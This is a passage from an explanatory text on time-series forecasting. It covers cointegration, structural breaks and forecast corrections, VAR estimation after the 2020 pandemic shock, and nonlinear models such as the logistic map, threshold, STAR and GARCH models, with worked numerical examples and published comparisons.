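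With three or more series, there can be several stationary combinations. The statistician Søren Johansen developed a method that estimates them together by maximum likelihood. The method depends on the rank of the matrix γβ′, which is the number of independent stationary combinations. If the rank is 0, the levels contain no useful information and a VAR in differences is correct. If it is N, the number of series, every series is already stationary and none needs differencing. If it is between 0 and N, an error-correction model is correct.

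### What a VAR in differences loses

A VAR in differences omits the gap, so in the wheat example without lagged changes, it forecasts that the prices will stay at 110 and 100 forever. The table compares its error variances with those of the true error-correction model, assuming uncorrelated innovations with variance 1.

| Months ahead | One town's price: with the gap | Without it | Increase | Difference between towns: with the gap | Without it | Increase |
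|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 21% | 2.00 | 2.86 | 43% |
| 2 | 1.58 | 2.00 | 27% | 2.32 | 4.00 | 72% |
| 4 | 2.59 | 3.16 | 22% | 2.38 | 4.64 | 95% |
| 12 | 6.60 | 7.19 | 9% | 2.38 | 4.76 | 100% |
| 50 | 25.60 | 26.19 | 2% | 2.38 | 4.76 | 100% |

For the price in one town, the loss matters mainly at short horizons. The current gap helps to predict the next few months, but further ahead nearly all the error comes from the wandering of the average price. For the difference between the towns, the loss grows with the horizon. Adding one lag of the changes to the model without the gap lowers its first figure from 1.21 to 1.15. More lags would lower it further, but only slowly, because the gap is already stationary and differencing the two prices overdifferences it.

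Christoffersen and Diebold showed that, by the usual squared-error measure, the benefit of modelling cointegration disappears at long horizons, where many economists had expected it to be greatest. This holds even when the alternative is a separate model for each series. In their example, one series is a random walk and the other equals it plus white noise. If the random walk's shocks and the white noise have equal variances, the separate model's error variance for the noisy series is 31% higher than the joint model's at one step and 5% higher at twelve. For the difference between the series, separate models give an error variance 62% higher at every horizon. A trader who bets on the spread between two interest rates therefore has more reason to model cointegration than someone who forecasts either rate ten years ahead.

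A VAR in levels keeps the gap, and the forecaster doesn't have to specify it. Engle and Granger note that its estimates satisfy the cointegration restrictions in large samples, but that imposing the restrictions can improve forecasts several steps ahead. Chen and Wang point out that neural forecasters can lose the same information if preprocessing removes the levels from their inputs, although a flexible model given the levels may learn the adjustment.

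Error correction can make forecasts worse if the normal gap changes. If a new tax makes wheat permanently 10 units more expensive in one town, an error-correction model will keep forecasting that the prices will converge, while a VAR in differences will forecast from the new gap as soon as it appears in the data. Hendry gives this as the reason cointegration has had mixed results in economic forecasting.

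## What happens to forecasts when the process itself changes?

A structural break is a lasting change in the mean, trend, variance or coefficients of a process. A unit root is a different problem. A random walk, which has a unit root, wanders under a fixed rule, so a model fitted to its past changes still describes its future ones. After a structural break, the fitted coefficients describe the old process, and forecasts can miss in the same direction at every date until somebody corrects or re-estimates the model.

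### A shift in the mean

Consider again the AR(1) with a mean of 100, a coefficient of 0.7 and innovations with a standard deviation of 2. The forecaster knows the exact equation, yₜ = 30 + 0.7yₜ₋₁ + εₜ. Just after the forecaster fits the model, the mean moves to 120, and the true equation becomes

yₜ = 36 + 0.7yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

One-step forecasts are now 6 too low on average, even though each uses the latest value. The mean squared error rises from 4 to 6² + 4 = 40, and the 95% interval of ±3.9 contains the outcome only about 15% of the time.

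Longer forecasts are worse. Once the series has settled around 120, a typical value is 20 above the mean in the old equation, so the equation forecasts a fall back toward 100. The twelve-step forecast averages 100.3, nearly 20 too low.

Before the break, the naive forecast has a one-step mean squared error of 4.7, slightly worse than the model's. After the break, the naive forecast follows the series up to the new mean. Its average error is 6 at the first step, 4.2 at the second and 2.9 at the third, and its mean squared error soon returns to 4.7.

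### Why forecasts fail

The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry built a general account of forecast failure around this mechanism. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) define forecast failure as forecasts being significantly less accurate than the forecaster expected. They argue that shifts in the mean cause most forecast failures, and that a badly specified model rarely causes one by itself.

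If a model omits a useful variable but the process stays the same, its forecasts are less precise but not biased, because the variable's deviations from its mean average zero. The model's fit to past data already reflects this loss of precision, so the forecasts are about as accurate as expected. In the AR(1) example, by contrast, the model was exactly right until the break, but its forecasts failed afterward.

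Changes in other coefficients do less damage if the mean stays the same. If the autoregressive coefficient falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the mean remains 100, the old model's forecasts are still right on average, and their mean squared error is 4.7 instead of 4. *Small Sample Properties of Forecasts from Autoregressive Models under Structural Breaks*, by Pesaran and Timmermann, shows that forecasts from autoregressions in general remain unbiased when the mean is unchanged. If the constant in the equation stays at 30 instead, the same fall in the coefficient lowers the mean from 100 to about 43, and the old model forecasts badly.

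VARs and error-correction models share this weakness because they also forecast a return to an estimated mean or to an old gap between series, as with the wheat prices after a new tax. *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy* (Hendry, 2000) classifies the sources of forecast error without assuming a particular model. It similarly concludes that shifts in fixed components, such as means, are a major cause of systematic failure, while other sources seem to pose fewer problems.

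### When a break looks like a unit root

A break can also mislead the tests that forecasters use to decide whether to difference. Suppose a series has 100 values before its mean moves to 120 and 100 after. Nearly all the early values lie below the overall average and nearly all the later ones lie above it, so the series rarely crosses it. An AR(1) fitted to the whole series has a coefficient of about 0.98 instead of 0.7. The Dickey–Fuller statistic is about −1.6, well short of the −2.86 needed to reject a unit root.

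Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, showed that standard tests can fail in this way however long the record is, and developed tests that allow for one change in the level or slope of the trend. These tests rejected a unit root in 11 of the 14 US macroeconomic series that Nelson and Plosser had studied, after allowing for a drop in level at the 1929 crash. They also rejected a unit root in postwar output, with a change in slope at the 1973 oil shock. On this reading, those were the only two shocks with lasting effects.

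The result depends on treating the break dates as known. Choosing a date after looking at the data makes a unit root easier to reject. Later tests that corrected for this gave more support for unit roots.

Mistaking a break for a unit root can help a forecaster. Differencing removes the fixed mean, so the forecasts stay close to the naive forecast and adapt to the new level. The drawbacks are a slightly larger one-step error and an interval that keeps widening as the horizon grows. At twelve steps the interval would be about ±15, when ±5.5 would be enough.

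### How common is instability?

Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, tested 76 monthly US series from 1959 to 1993, including output, employment, prices, interest rates and money. They fitted an autoregression with six lags to each series. Then, for each of the 5,700 ordered pairs, they fitted an equation that uses the past of one series to help forecast the other.

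One of their tests, the Quandt likelihood ratio, checks every break date in the middle 70% of the record and uses the one with the strongest evidence of a change. It rejected constant coefficients at the 5% level for half of the individual series, including all the interest rates and inflation rates. A test designed for gradual drift rejected constancy at the 10% level for more than 70% of the pairs. Rossi (2021) cites the published version of this study and later work by Stock and Watson as evidence of instability in a wide variety of macroeconomic and financial series.

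Stock and Watson rarely rejected stability when they used tests that add up a model's residuals, although these tests are good at finding shifts in the constant. This result does not fit well with Clements and Hendry's emphasis on the mean. A possible explanation is that Stock and Watson differenced most of the series first, which turns a lasting jump in the level into one unusual change and leaves the mean of the other changes the same.

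### Correcting the forecast

The quickest remedy keeps the old coefficients and adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. Forecasters call this an intercept correction. If the last forecast was 6 too low, the next one goes up by 6. For the AR(1), the corrected forecast of yₜ works out as

yₜ₋₁ + 0.7(yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂)

The constant cancels, so the forecast no longer depends on whether the mean is 100 or 120. Castle and colleagues show that the same holds for systems of several series, where correcting the forecast by the last error is equivalent to differencing the model after estimating it.

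The correction also adds the last random shock to the next forecast. The forecast error then contains two shocks instead of one, which doubles its variance from 4 to 8. Averaging the last four errors reduces the variance to 5, but the correction then takes four steps to adjust fully to the shift. The table gives one-step mean squared errors for the AR(1) example.

| Steps after the break | Average level | Old model | Naive | Corrected by last error | Corrected by average of last four |
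|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 100 | 4 | 4.7 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 106 | 40 | 40.7 | 44 | 41 |
| 2 | 110.2 | 40 | 22.3 | 8 | 25.3 |
| 3 | 113.1 | 40 | 13.3 | 8 | 14 |
| 4 | 115.2 | 40 | 8.9 | 8 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 116.6 | 40 | 6.8 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 | 119.7 | 40 | 4.7 | 8 | 5 |

None of the methods predicts the break itself. That would require early information about its cause, such as pending legislation, and a model that already uses that information.

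Castle and colleagues tried these corrections on UK data. They estimated models of year-on-year GDP growth on data up to the end of 2007 and forecast one quarter ahead from 2008 to mid-2011. They also estimated models of annual unemployment on data from 1865 to 2008 and forecast one year ahead from 2009 to 2014. The table gives root mean squared errors in percentage points.

| Model | GDP growth: uncorrected | GDP growth: corrected | Unemployment: uncorrected | Unemployment: corrected |
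|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.65 | 0.98 | – | – |
| VAR | 2.04 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Error-correction model | – | – | 1.08 | 1.37 |
| Naive | 1.61 | – | 1.00 | – |

The corrections cut the errors by 40% or more for GDP growth, which collapsed in 2008, but raised them by more than a fifth for unemployment. Output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%, and the uncorrected models forecast it well. The corrections had no shift to offset, so they only added noise. Both comparisons are small, with at most 14 forecasts for GDP growth and six for unemployment. In two earlier periods when unemployment did shift, 1944–1949 and 1975–1980, methods that adapt quickly did best.

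### How much old data to keep

Re-estimating the model takes longer to work but can correct every coefficient. The forecaster then has to decide how far back the data should go. Including older data makes the estimates less variable but biases them towards the old process.

The trade-off is easiest to see with white noise around a mean that has shifted by δ. The forecast is the average of the latest observations, v₁ of them from before the break and v₂ from after. Its mean squared error is

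σ² + δ²[v₁/(v₁ + v₂)]² + σ²/(v₁ + v₂)

The first term is unavoidable noise, the second is squared bias and the third is estimation variance. The table leaves out the first term and is calculated for σ = 2 and a break five observations ago.

| Pre-break values included | Estimation variance | Squared bias, shift of 1 | Total | Squared bias, shift of 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
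| 3 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 2.25 | 2.75 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 10.24 | 10.40 |
| 95 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 14.44 | 14.48 |

Keeping three observations from the old process gives the best forecast after a shift of 1, but keeping even one makes the forecast worse after a shift of 4.

Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, prove that using more pre-break data in a regression helps if the shift is small, if few observations have accumulated since, or if the noise was smaller before the break than after. Their proof assumes that the predictors are independent of all shocks, past and future. Lagged values of the series itself violate that assumption, so the result is not guaranteed to hold for ARIMA and VAR models, though it can still serve as a guide.

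The forecaster rarely knows the date or size of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann suggest trying several starting dates for the estimation data and choosing the one that would have best forecast the most recent observations. They expect this to work for large, clear breaks. For small ones, they prefer to average forecasts from many estimation windows so that the result doesn't depend on a single date. Choosing by recent performance also means reserving the latest observations for testing when post-break data are already scarce.

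Another option is to give older observations less weight, as in simple exponential smoothing. With a weight of 0.3 on the latest value, only 17% of a shift in the mean remains uncorrected after five observations, but estimation noise adds 18% to the error variance when the mean is stable. A weight of 0.1 reduces that increase to 5% but leaves 59% of the shift uncorrected.

### Detecting a break

Ideally, a forecaster would use all the data while the process is stable and discard the old data as soon as the process changes. A forecaster can detect a change sooner when it is large relative to the noise. In the AR(1) example, the shift of 20 produces errors that average 3σ, so one or two errors are enough to detect it. A shift of 4 produces errors that average only 1.2, or 0.6σ, and it takes about 11 of them before their average is two standard errors from zero.

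Castle and colleagues point out that when a forecast has a large error, one data point cannot distinguish a break from a measurement error, and that the two call for opposite corrections. If a shop's latest sales figure reflects a new level of demand, the next forecast should move towards it, but if somebody mistyped the figure, the forecast should ignore it.

A run of errors is more informative. In *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry treat increasingly large errors of the same sign as evidence of a change in trend. They first offset the errors with intercept corrections, then replace the corrections with an estimate of the new path. Chen and Wang describe methods that estimate the number of breaks, their dates and the coefficients between them, and note that researchers have recently trained neural networks to detect breaks. Change-point methods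 still need shifts large enough to detect and enough data between them.

### Coefficients that drift

If the process changes gradually, the forecaster can let the coefficients change too. A common choice makes each coefficient a random walk:

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ + ηₜ

The variance of η (eta) controls how fast the coefficient can move. The model is an ordinary autoregression if the variance is zero, but the estimates follow the latest noise if it is large. Choosing a window involves the same trade-off, which gets harder as the model grows because there are more coefficients to track. A VAR with three series and four lags has 39.

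Stock and Watson tested whether such models could use the instability they had found to improve forecasts. They compared the one-month-ahead errors of 16 models for every pair of series. A model with constant coefficients, either fixed or re-estimated on all the data to date, was the most accurate for 57% of the pairs. A two-series model with drifting coefficients was best for only 10%, usually by a small margin. A test can therefore show convincingly that coefficients have changed even when the change is too irregular to improve a forecast. Updating still gave some protection against large errors, since in a small fraction of cases the models with fixed coefficients did very badly while those that updated did well.

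Many neural forecasters use attention, which weights past observations differently depending on the recent history. Chen and Wang point out that this lets a forecast respond to changed inputs but does not by itself describe how the process changes. *MACROCAST* nevertheless cites 2026 evidence that the pretrained model Chronos-2 outperforms VARs most in crises.

### Vector autoregressions after March 2020

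In April 2020, the US unemployment rate rose by 10 percentage points to 14.7%, about 100 times the typical monthly change. Forecasters had to decide whether to treat the pandemic months as ordinary data, give them less weight or leave them out.

*How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020) studies a monthly VAR of unemployment, employment, consumption and prices, with 13 lags and data from December 1988 to May 2020. It estimates that the shocks in March, April and May 2020 were about 17, 70 and 20 times their usual size. Least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, so one error 70 times the usual size counts as much as 4,900 ordinary ones. With the coefficients from before March 2020, those three months would account for over 90% of the total squared error in more than 31 years of data.

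Their model uses shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards preset values, and estimates the strength of the pull from the data. When they treated the pandemic months as ordinary observations, the pull weakened and the coefficients changed to fit the extreme values. The estimated effects of a shock to unemployment then grew explosively.

"How to Estimate a VAR after March 2020" proposes multiplying all the innovations at date t by a common factor sₜ. The factor is 1 before March 2020, takes a separate estimated value in each of March, April and May, and then decays back towards 1. Estimation divides each month's data by its factor, so April 2020 gets about 1/4,900 of the normal weight. The estimated responses to a shock are nearly the same as those from a VAR that leaves out the three months.

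The two approaches differ much more in their forecast intervals. A VAR estimated without the pandemic months assumes that shocks return to normal size immediately. Lenza and Primiceri centred their assumption on a decay of 20% a month. At that rate, shocks 20 times their normal size in May 2020 would still be about 16 times normal in June and 5 times in December, and would be within 30% of normal by the end of 2021. They could not test this assumption with data up to May 2020.

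Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, argue for the simpler approach. They took a VAR of 11 monthly and quarterly US series that they had built before the pandemic, estimated its coefficients only on data through January 2020, and published forecasts every month from April 2020 to August 2021. Each forecast still started from the latest data.

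The early forecasts were poor. In April, the model forecast a 2.8% fall in second-quarter GDP, but the actual fall was 9.4%. In May, it forecast that GDP would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, because past recessions had faded slowly. GDP had returned to that level by then. When the pandemic data were included in the estimation, the May forecast was even worse, putting GDP more than 40% down by the end of 2020. But from July, the original model was about as accurate as the median professional forecaster.

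Schorfheide and Song also tried Lenza and Primiceri's method on the same series. In 2021, it gave similar point forecasts but much wider intervals. Those intervals looked unreasonable in hindsight because the estimated volatility faded too slowly. Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping March to June 2020 and keeping later months. Their evidence is plots of 17 monthly forecasts from one unusual episode, so it cannot show how often either method's intervals would contain the outcome.

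The disagreement is mostly about how long the volatility lasted. Assuming an immediate return to normal was risky in June 2020, when the next shock could have been almost any size, and much safer a year later. In the 2020 abstract of *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, Lenza and Primiceri wrote that ignoring the pandemic data "vastly underestimates uncertainty", but in the published version (2022) they wrote only that it may do so. *Pandemic Priors* offers an intermediate option, which adjusts for each extreme month separately and has a setting that controls how much of the month's movement the adjustment absorbs. Absorbing all of it corresponds to dropping the month. In the paper's application, the best setting discounted most of the information in those months but kept some.

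## What does a linear model miss when dependence is nonlinear?

Even when the rule behind a series never changes, a linear model can miss a great deal if the next value depends on past values in a way that no weighted sum of them can express. The model then leaves predictable variation in its residuals, which can look exactly like white noise.

### What Wold's theorem guarantees

The theoretical case for linear models rests on a theorem by the statistician Herman Wold. It states that every weakly stationary series has the form

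yₜ = dₜ + εₜ + ψ₁εₜ₋₁ + ψ₂εₜ₋₂ + …

Here dₜ is the part of the series that a linear rule can predict perfectly from the distant past, such as a constant mean or a fixed sine wave. The innovations εₜ are white noise, and each one is the error of the best linear one-step forecast. The squares of the weights ψ have a finite sum. A few autoregressive and moving-average terms can usually approximate these weights well, which is why ARIMA suits so many stationary series.

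The theorem guarantees only that the innovations are uncorrelated, so no weighted sum of past values can predict them. They may still depend on one another, in which case a nonlinear rule can predict them. Kock and Teräsvirta (2010), in *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models*, give an example that multiplies a past value by a past shock. With a coefficient of 0.6, it is

yₜ = 0.6yₜ₋₂εₜ₋₁ + εₜ

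If the shocks are independent with a variance of 1, every autocorrelation of y is zero. The best linear forecast is therefore the mean, 0, with an error variance of 1.56. A forecaster who knows the equation and can reconstruct the shocks has an error variance of 1, which is 36% lower. Kock and Teräsvirta acknowledge that such models, called bilinear, have had little success in economic forecasting.

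### A predictable series that looks like noise

The logistic map is a more extreme case, because it contains no random shocks at all:

xₜ₊₁ = 4xₜ(1 − xₜ)

Starting from 0.2, the map produces 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82 and 0.59. If the starting value comes from the map's long-run distribution, the series is stationary, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.125.

Its autocorrelations are all zero because of a symmetry. Any two values equally far above and below 0.5 are equally common and lead to the same future. For example, 0.2 and 0.8 are both followed by 0.64. A plot of each value against the next is an upside-down U, and the best straight line through it is flat.

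ARIMA therefore treats the series as white noise. It forecasts 0.5 at every horizon, with a mean squared error of 0.125. The usual 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 1.19, which is wider than the range of possible values. The residuals pass the Ljung–Box test, apart from occasional false positives, because they have no autocorrelation.

But the equation can also be written as xₜ₊₁ = 1 − 4(xₜ − 0.5)², so a regression that includes the squared deviation from 0.5 predicts the next value exactly.

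### How far ahead can anyone forecast it?

Knowing the exact rule helps only for a limited time, because small errors in the starting value grow. Each step multiplies a small error by the slope of the curve, 4 − 8x. The size of this factor ranges from 0 at x = 0.5 to 4 at x = 0 or 1. Its geometric average is 2, so errors double per step on average. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million. The table shows two series whose starting values differ by one millionth.

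| Steps ahead | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.200001 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58542 | 0.58538 | −0.00004 |
| 10 | 0.1478 | 0.1487 | 0.0009 |
| 15 | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| 18 | 0.232 | 0.544 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.820 | 0.031 | −0.789 |

The Lyapunov exponent is the average logarithmic growth rate of small errors. For this map, it is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. A positive exponent in a bounded series is the usual sign of chaos.

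Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about ten steps. An error in the coefficient 4 grows in much the same way, so a forecaster who has to estimate it faces the same limit.

With a starting error of one millionth, forecasts from the true rule become less accurate than a constant forecast of 0.5 after about 19 steps. Further ahead, the forecast and the outcome are practically unrelated. Each has a variance of 0.125, so the mean squared error is 0.25, twice that of the constant forecast. At long horizons, ARIMA's forecast of the mean is therefore the best available point forecast.

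### Nonlinearity and non-stationarity are separate problems

Differencing removes the non-stationarity of a random walk, which is a linear process, but it does not remove nonlinear dependence. The logistic map is nonlinear and already stationary, and differencing it only doubles its variance, as it does for white noise.

Nonlinearity and non-stationarity can look alike in a plot. Kock and Teräsvirta describe a model whose constant switches whenever a past value crosses a threshold. The series looks non-stationary because its level shifts from time to time, but it stays within bounds and is stationary. Lanne and Saikkonen, who proposed the model, fitted it to two interest rates. Other regime models are non-stationary, and Chen and Wang point out that the presence of regimes does not show whether a series is stationary.

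A record with only one shift in level cannot show whether the shift was a structural break or the first visit to a second regime. The difference affects the forecast because a regime model forecasts an eventual return to the old level.

### Regimes

A threshold autoregression uses one linear equation when a past value is low and another when it is high. With one lag and a threshold r, the model is

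yₜ = c₁ + φ₁yₜ₋₁ + εₜ if yₜ₋₁ ≤ r

yₜ = c₂ + φ₂yₜ₋₁ + εₜ if yₜ₋₁ > r

Software estimates the model by fitting both equations by least squares at many values of r and keeping the value with the smallest total squared error. Such a model can describe a series like unemployment, which tends to rise quickly in recessions and fall slowly afterwards.

A smooth transition autoregression (STAR) blends the two equations instead of switching between them. In the common logistic version, the weight on the second equation is

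G = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(yₜ₋₁ − r)))

The weight rises from 0 to 1 as yₜ₋₁ passes r. A large γ makes the change almost as sharp as a threshold. If γ is 0, the weight is always one half and the model is linear.

In a Markov-switching model, the regime is hidden and changes at random, with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current regime. Suppose an economy grows by 1% a quarter in expansions and shrinks by 0.5% a quarter in recessions. An expansion has a 95% chance of continuing into the next quarter, and a recession has a 75% chance. Expansions then last 20 quarters on average and recessions last 4, so the economy spends a sixth of its time in recession and grows by an average of 0.75% a quarter over the long run.

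If the economy is known to be in recession now, the regime model's growth forecasts for the next four quarters are −0.13%, 0.14%, 0.32% and 0.45%. The gap from average growth shrinks by 30% a quarter, as in an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.7, so a linear model can reproduce the shape of the recovery. The regime model's advantage must come from detecting the current regime sooner in noisy data, or from its forecast distribution, which can have a separate peak for each regime.

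Forecasting several steps ahead takes more work with a nonlinear model. ARIMA forecasts set future shocks to zero, but doing the same in a nonlinear model biases the forecast. Suppose y is the square of the previous value of x, and x is an AR(1) with a mean of 0, a coefficient of 0.7 and shocks with a standard deviation of 2. If x is 10 now, its next value is forecast to be 7, and squaring that gives a two-step forecast of 49 for y. The true expected value is 49 + 4 = 53, because the shock's variance of 4 adds to the expected square. Kock and Teräsvirta recommend simulating many future paths and averaging them, drawing the shocks from past residuals if their distribution is unknown.

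### Growth that levels off

Sales of a new product often grow slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as the market fills up. A common description is the logistic curve,

yₜ = K/(1 + exp(−g(t − t₀)))

where K is the ceiling, g is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date at which the series reaches half the ceiling. An ARIMA model that extrapolates a trend does so in a straight line. The table compares two such lines with a logistic curve that has K = 100, g = 0.2 and t₀ = 30. One line extends the average past change, as with one difference and a constant. The other extends the latest change, a simple stand-in for a model with two differences.

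| Forecast origin | Steps ahead | Actual | Average past change | Latest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date 30 (value 50) | 10 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 99.8 |
| Date 30 (value 50) | 20 | 98.2 | 83.2 | 149.7 |
| Date 40 (value 88.1) | 10 | 98.2 | 110.0 | 110.7 |
| Date 40 (value 88.1) | 20 | 99.8 | 132.0 | 133.4 |

From date 30, forecasts based on the average change are too low because the average includes the slow early years. From date 40, both methods overshoot the ceiling. A trend that gradually flattens, as in damped exponential smoothing, would reduce the overshoot.

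If the forecaster knows the ceiling K, they can transform the data to log(yₜ/(K − yₜ)), which equals g(t − t₀), a straight line that a linear model can extend. Estimating K from early data is much harder. When sales are at 5, their growth rate is 95% of g if K is 100 and 97.5% of g if K is 200, a difference that even modest noise hides.

A close discrete-time approximation of this curve is yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + gyₜ(1 − yₜ/K). With g = 0.2, it levels off smoothly at K. With g = 3, it is the logistic map on a different scale, and its behavior is chaotic.

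### Volatility that clusters

Share returns are hard to forecast from their own past, but large movements tend to follow large movements of either sign. The economist Robert Engle introduced a model of this pattern, called ARCH (autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity), in 1982. Tim Bollerslev generalised it to GARCH in 1986. The most common form is

yₜ = μ + εₜ, with εₜ = σₜzₜ

σₜ² = ω + αεₜ₋₁² + βσₜ₋₁²

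The z values are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The conditional variance σₜ² rises after a large shock in either direction and then decays towards ω/(1 − α − β). Setting β to 0 gives the simplest ARCH model.

Suppose ω = 0.05, α = 0.1 and β = 0.85, so the long-run variance is 1. If the current variance is 1 and the current shock is 4, the next variance is 0.05 + 0.1 × 16 + 0.85 × 1 = 2.5. With normal z values, the correct 95% interval is μ ± 3.1. A model with constant variance would give μ ± 1.96, which contains the next value 78% of the time. In a calm period with a variance of 0.5, that interval contains the next value more than 99% of the time.

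The point forecast is μ in both models, so measures based on point forecasts do not reveal the problem. The extra variance shrinks by 5% a step. Ten steps after the variance reached 2.5, its expected value is still 1.9.

Random variation in the coefficients has a similar effect. Kock and Teräsvirta show that a model whose autoregressive coefficient varies independently around a fixed value is equivalent to one with a constant coefficient and a changing error variance. The variance is larger when the previous value is far from zero.

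### Testing for the dependence that is left

The usual check for volatility clustering is the McLeod–Li test, which applies the Ljung–Box test to the squared residuals. Engle's alternative regresses the squared residuals on q of their own lags and multiplies the R² by the number of observations. If there is no clustering, this product approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with q degrees of freedom.

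The effect can be hard to detect in a short series. In the GARCH example with normal z values, the lag-1 autocorrelation of the squares is about 0.18, which is within the white-noise margin of about ±0.2 for 100 observations but outside the margin of about ±0.06 for 1,000. Combining several lags helps, because these autocorrelations fall by only 5% per lag.

Tests on squared residuals do not detect every kind of dependence. For the logistic map, rearranging the equation gives (xₜ − 0.5)² = (1 − xₜ₊₁)/4, so each squared deviation is a linear function of the next value. Because the values of the series are uncorrelated over time, the squared deviations are too, and the test would miss the dependence even though the series is perfectly predictable.

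The BDS test, named after Brock, Dechert and Scheinkman, checks for a broader range of patterns. It compares short runs of consecutive residuals and counts how often two runs are close, meaning within a chosen distance, at every position. If 20% of pairs of single values are close and the residuals are independent, about 4% of pairs of two-value runs should be close at both positions. In the logistic map, close values tend to have close successors, so the share is higher. The test divides the difference between the observed and expected shares by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution.

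A BDS rejection shows only that the residuals are not independent draws from one distribution. Nonlinearity can cause it, but so can changing volatility, a structural break or autocorrelation that the linear model missed.

Other tests are designed to detect a specific kind of nonlinearity. Teräsvirta (2006), in *Forecasting economic variables with nonlinear models*, advises testing linearity before fitting any model that includes a linear one as a special case. If the series is linear, the two regimes of a threshold model are identical, so any threshold fits equally well and the estimated threshold is meaningless. One simple test adds squares and products of the lagged values to the regression and checks whether they improve the fit. With 12 lags, this adds 78 terms, so researchers look for versions with fewer terms.

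### How did nonlinear models do on economic data?

The largest early comparison, Stock and Watson's *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* (1999), covers 215 monthly US series, mostly from 1959 to 1996. They forecast each series 1, 6 and 12 months ahead with 49 methods, including autoregressions, exponential smoothing, neural networks and logistic STAR models. They re-estimated every model each month using only data up to that date, and fitted a separate equation for each horizon. If a method forecast a larger change than any seen before in that series, they replaced its forecast with the latest value.

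The table gives mean squared errors relative to an autoregression with four lags, averaged over the series. Values below 1 are better than this benchmark. The first three methods use a unit-root test to decide whether to difference and BIC to choose the model's size.

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Neural network | 1.02 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
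| Logistic STAR | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| No change | 1.76 | 2.14 | 1.83 |
| Average of all linear forecasts | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Average of all nonlinear forecasts | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Average of all 49 forecasts | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Some neural networks did slightly better than the one in the table, averaging 0.99 at one month. At six and twelve months, autoregressions had lower average losses than either class of nonlinear model. Before the correction for extreme forecasts, autoregressions did better at all three horizons, because the nonlinear models occasionally made errors ten times too large.

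Results varied widely between series. One month ahead, the neural network in the table beat the autoregression and the STAR model for eight of the eleven interest rates, but the autoregression was the best of the three for most trade and orders series. Nonlinear methods also produced very poor forecasts more often than linear ones. Twelve months ahead, every neural network had more than twice the benchmark's mean squared error for at least 2% of the series.

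Averaging worked surprisingly well, given that every method used only the past of the same series. The average of the nonlinear forecasts beat the average of the linear ones at all three horizons. This suggests that the series contained some usable nonlinearity, but that individual models estimated it too poorly to benefit. Choosing whichever method had recently done best gave average errors 1% to 10% above the benchmark's.

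Marcellino's 2002 study, which Kock and Teräsvirta summarise, compared 58 models on 480 euro-area series and also had mixed results. No neural network or STAR model ranked among the ten best overall, but these models were more likely than linear ones to rank in the top ten for individual series.

Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005), in *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions, and neural networks*, suspected that fixed specifications had put nonlinear models at a disadvantage. They forecast 47 monthly series from the G7 countries, covering production, unemployment, trade, inflation, money and interest rates, up to 12 months ahead. They used a nonlinear model only if a test rejected linearity for that series, and reconsidered the specification every 12 months. Smooth transition autoregressive (STAR) models chosen this way generally beat linear autoregressions, and did particularly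 well for unemployment. Results for neural networks were mixed.

The two studies differ in their countries, their series and their method of forecasting several steps ahead, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of careful specification. But Teräsvirta and colleagues also found that their STAR models beat several STAR models with fixed specifications on the same data, which is more direct evidence that careful specification matters. Teräsvirta's 2006 survey concluded that neither linear nor nonlinear models had generally performed better.

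### Why did nonlinear models often fail to win?

Many nonlinear effects matter only occasionally. In a 1998 study of US unemployment by Montgomery and colleagues, threshold and Markov-switching models forecast better than a linear autoregression while unemployment was rising rapidly, but not at other times. Suppose a regime model halves the squared error in 5% of months, but its extra coefficients raise the error by 3% in the rest. If the linear model's errors are equally large in all months, the regime model cuts the average squared error by 2.5% in the first group and adds 2.85% in the second, so it looks slightly worse overall. It could still be the better choice for someone who mainly needs to forecast recessions.

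Rare regimes are also hard to estimate. Thirty years of monthly data with three one-year recessions contain only 36 recession months. An autoregression with six lags has seven coefficients to estimate from those months, and the data include only three recession starts.

A simulation by Lundbergh and Teräsvirta, described by Kock and Teräsvirta, measures the cost of estimation. It uses a STAR model that moves between levels of about −1.9 and 1.9:

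yₜ = −0.19 + 0.38/(1 + exp(−10yₜ₋₁)) + 0.9yₜ₋₁ + 0.4εₜ

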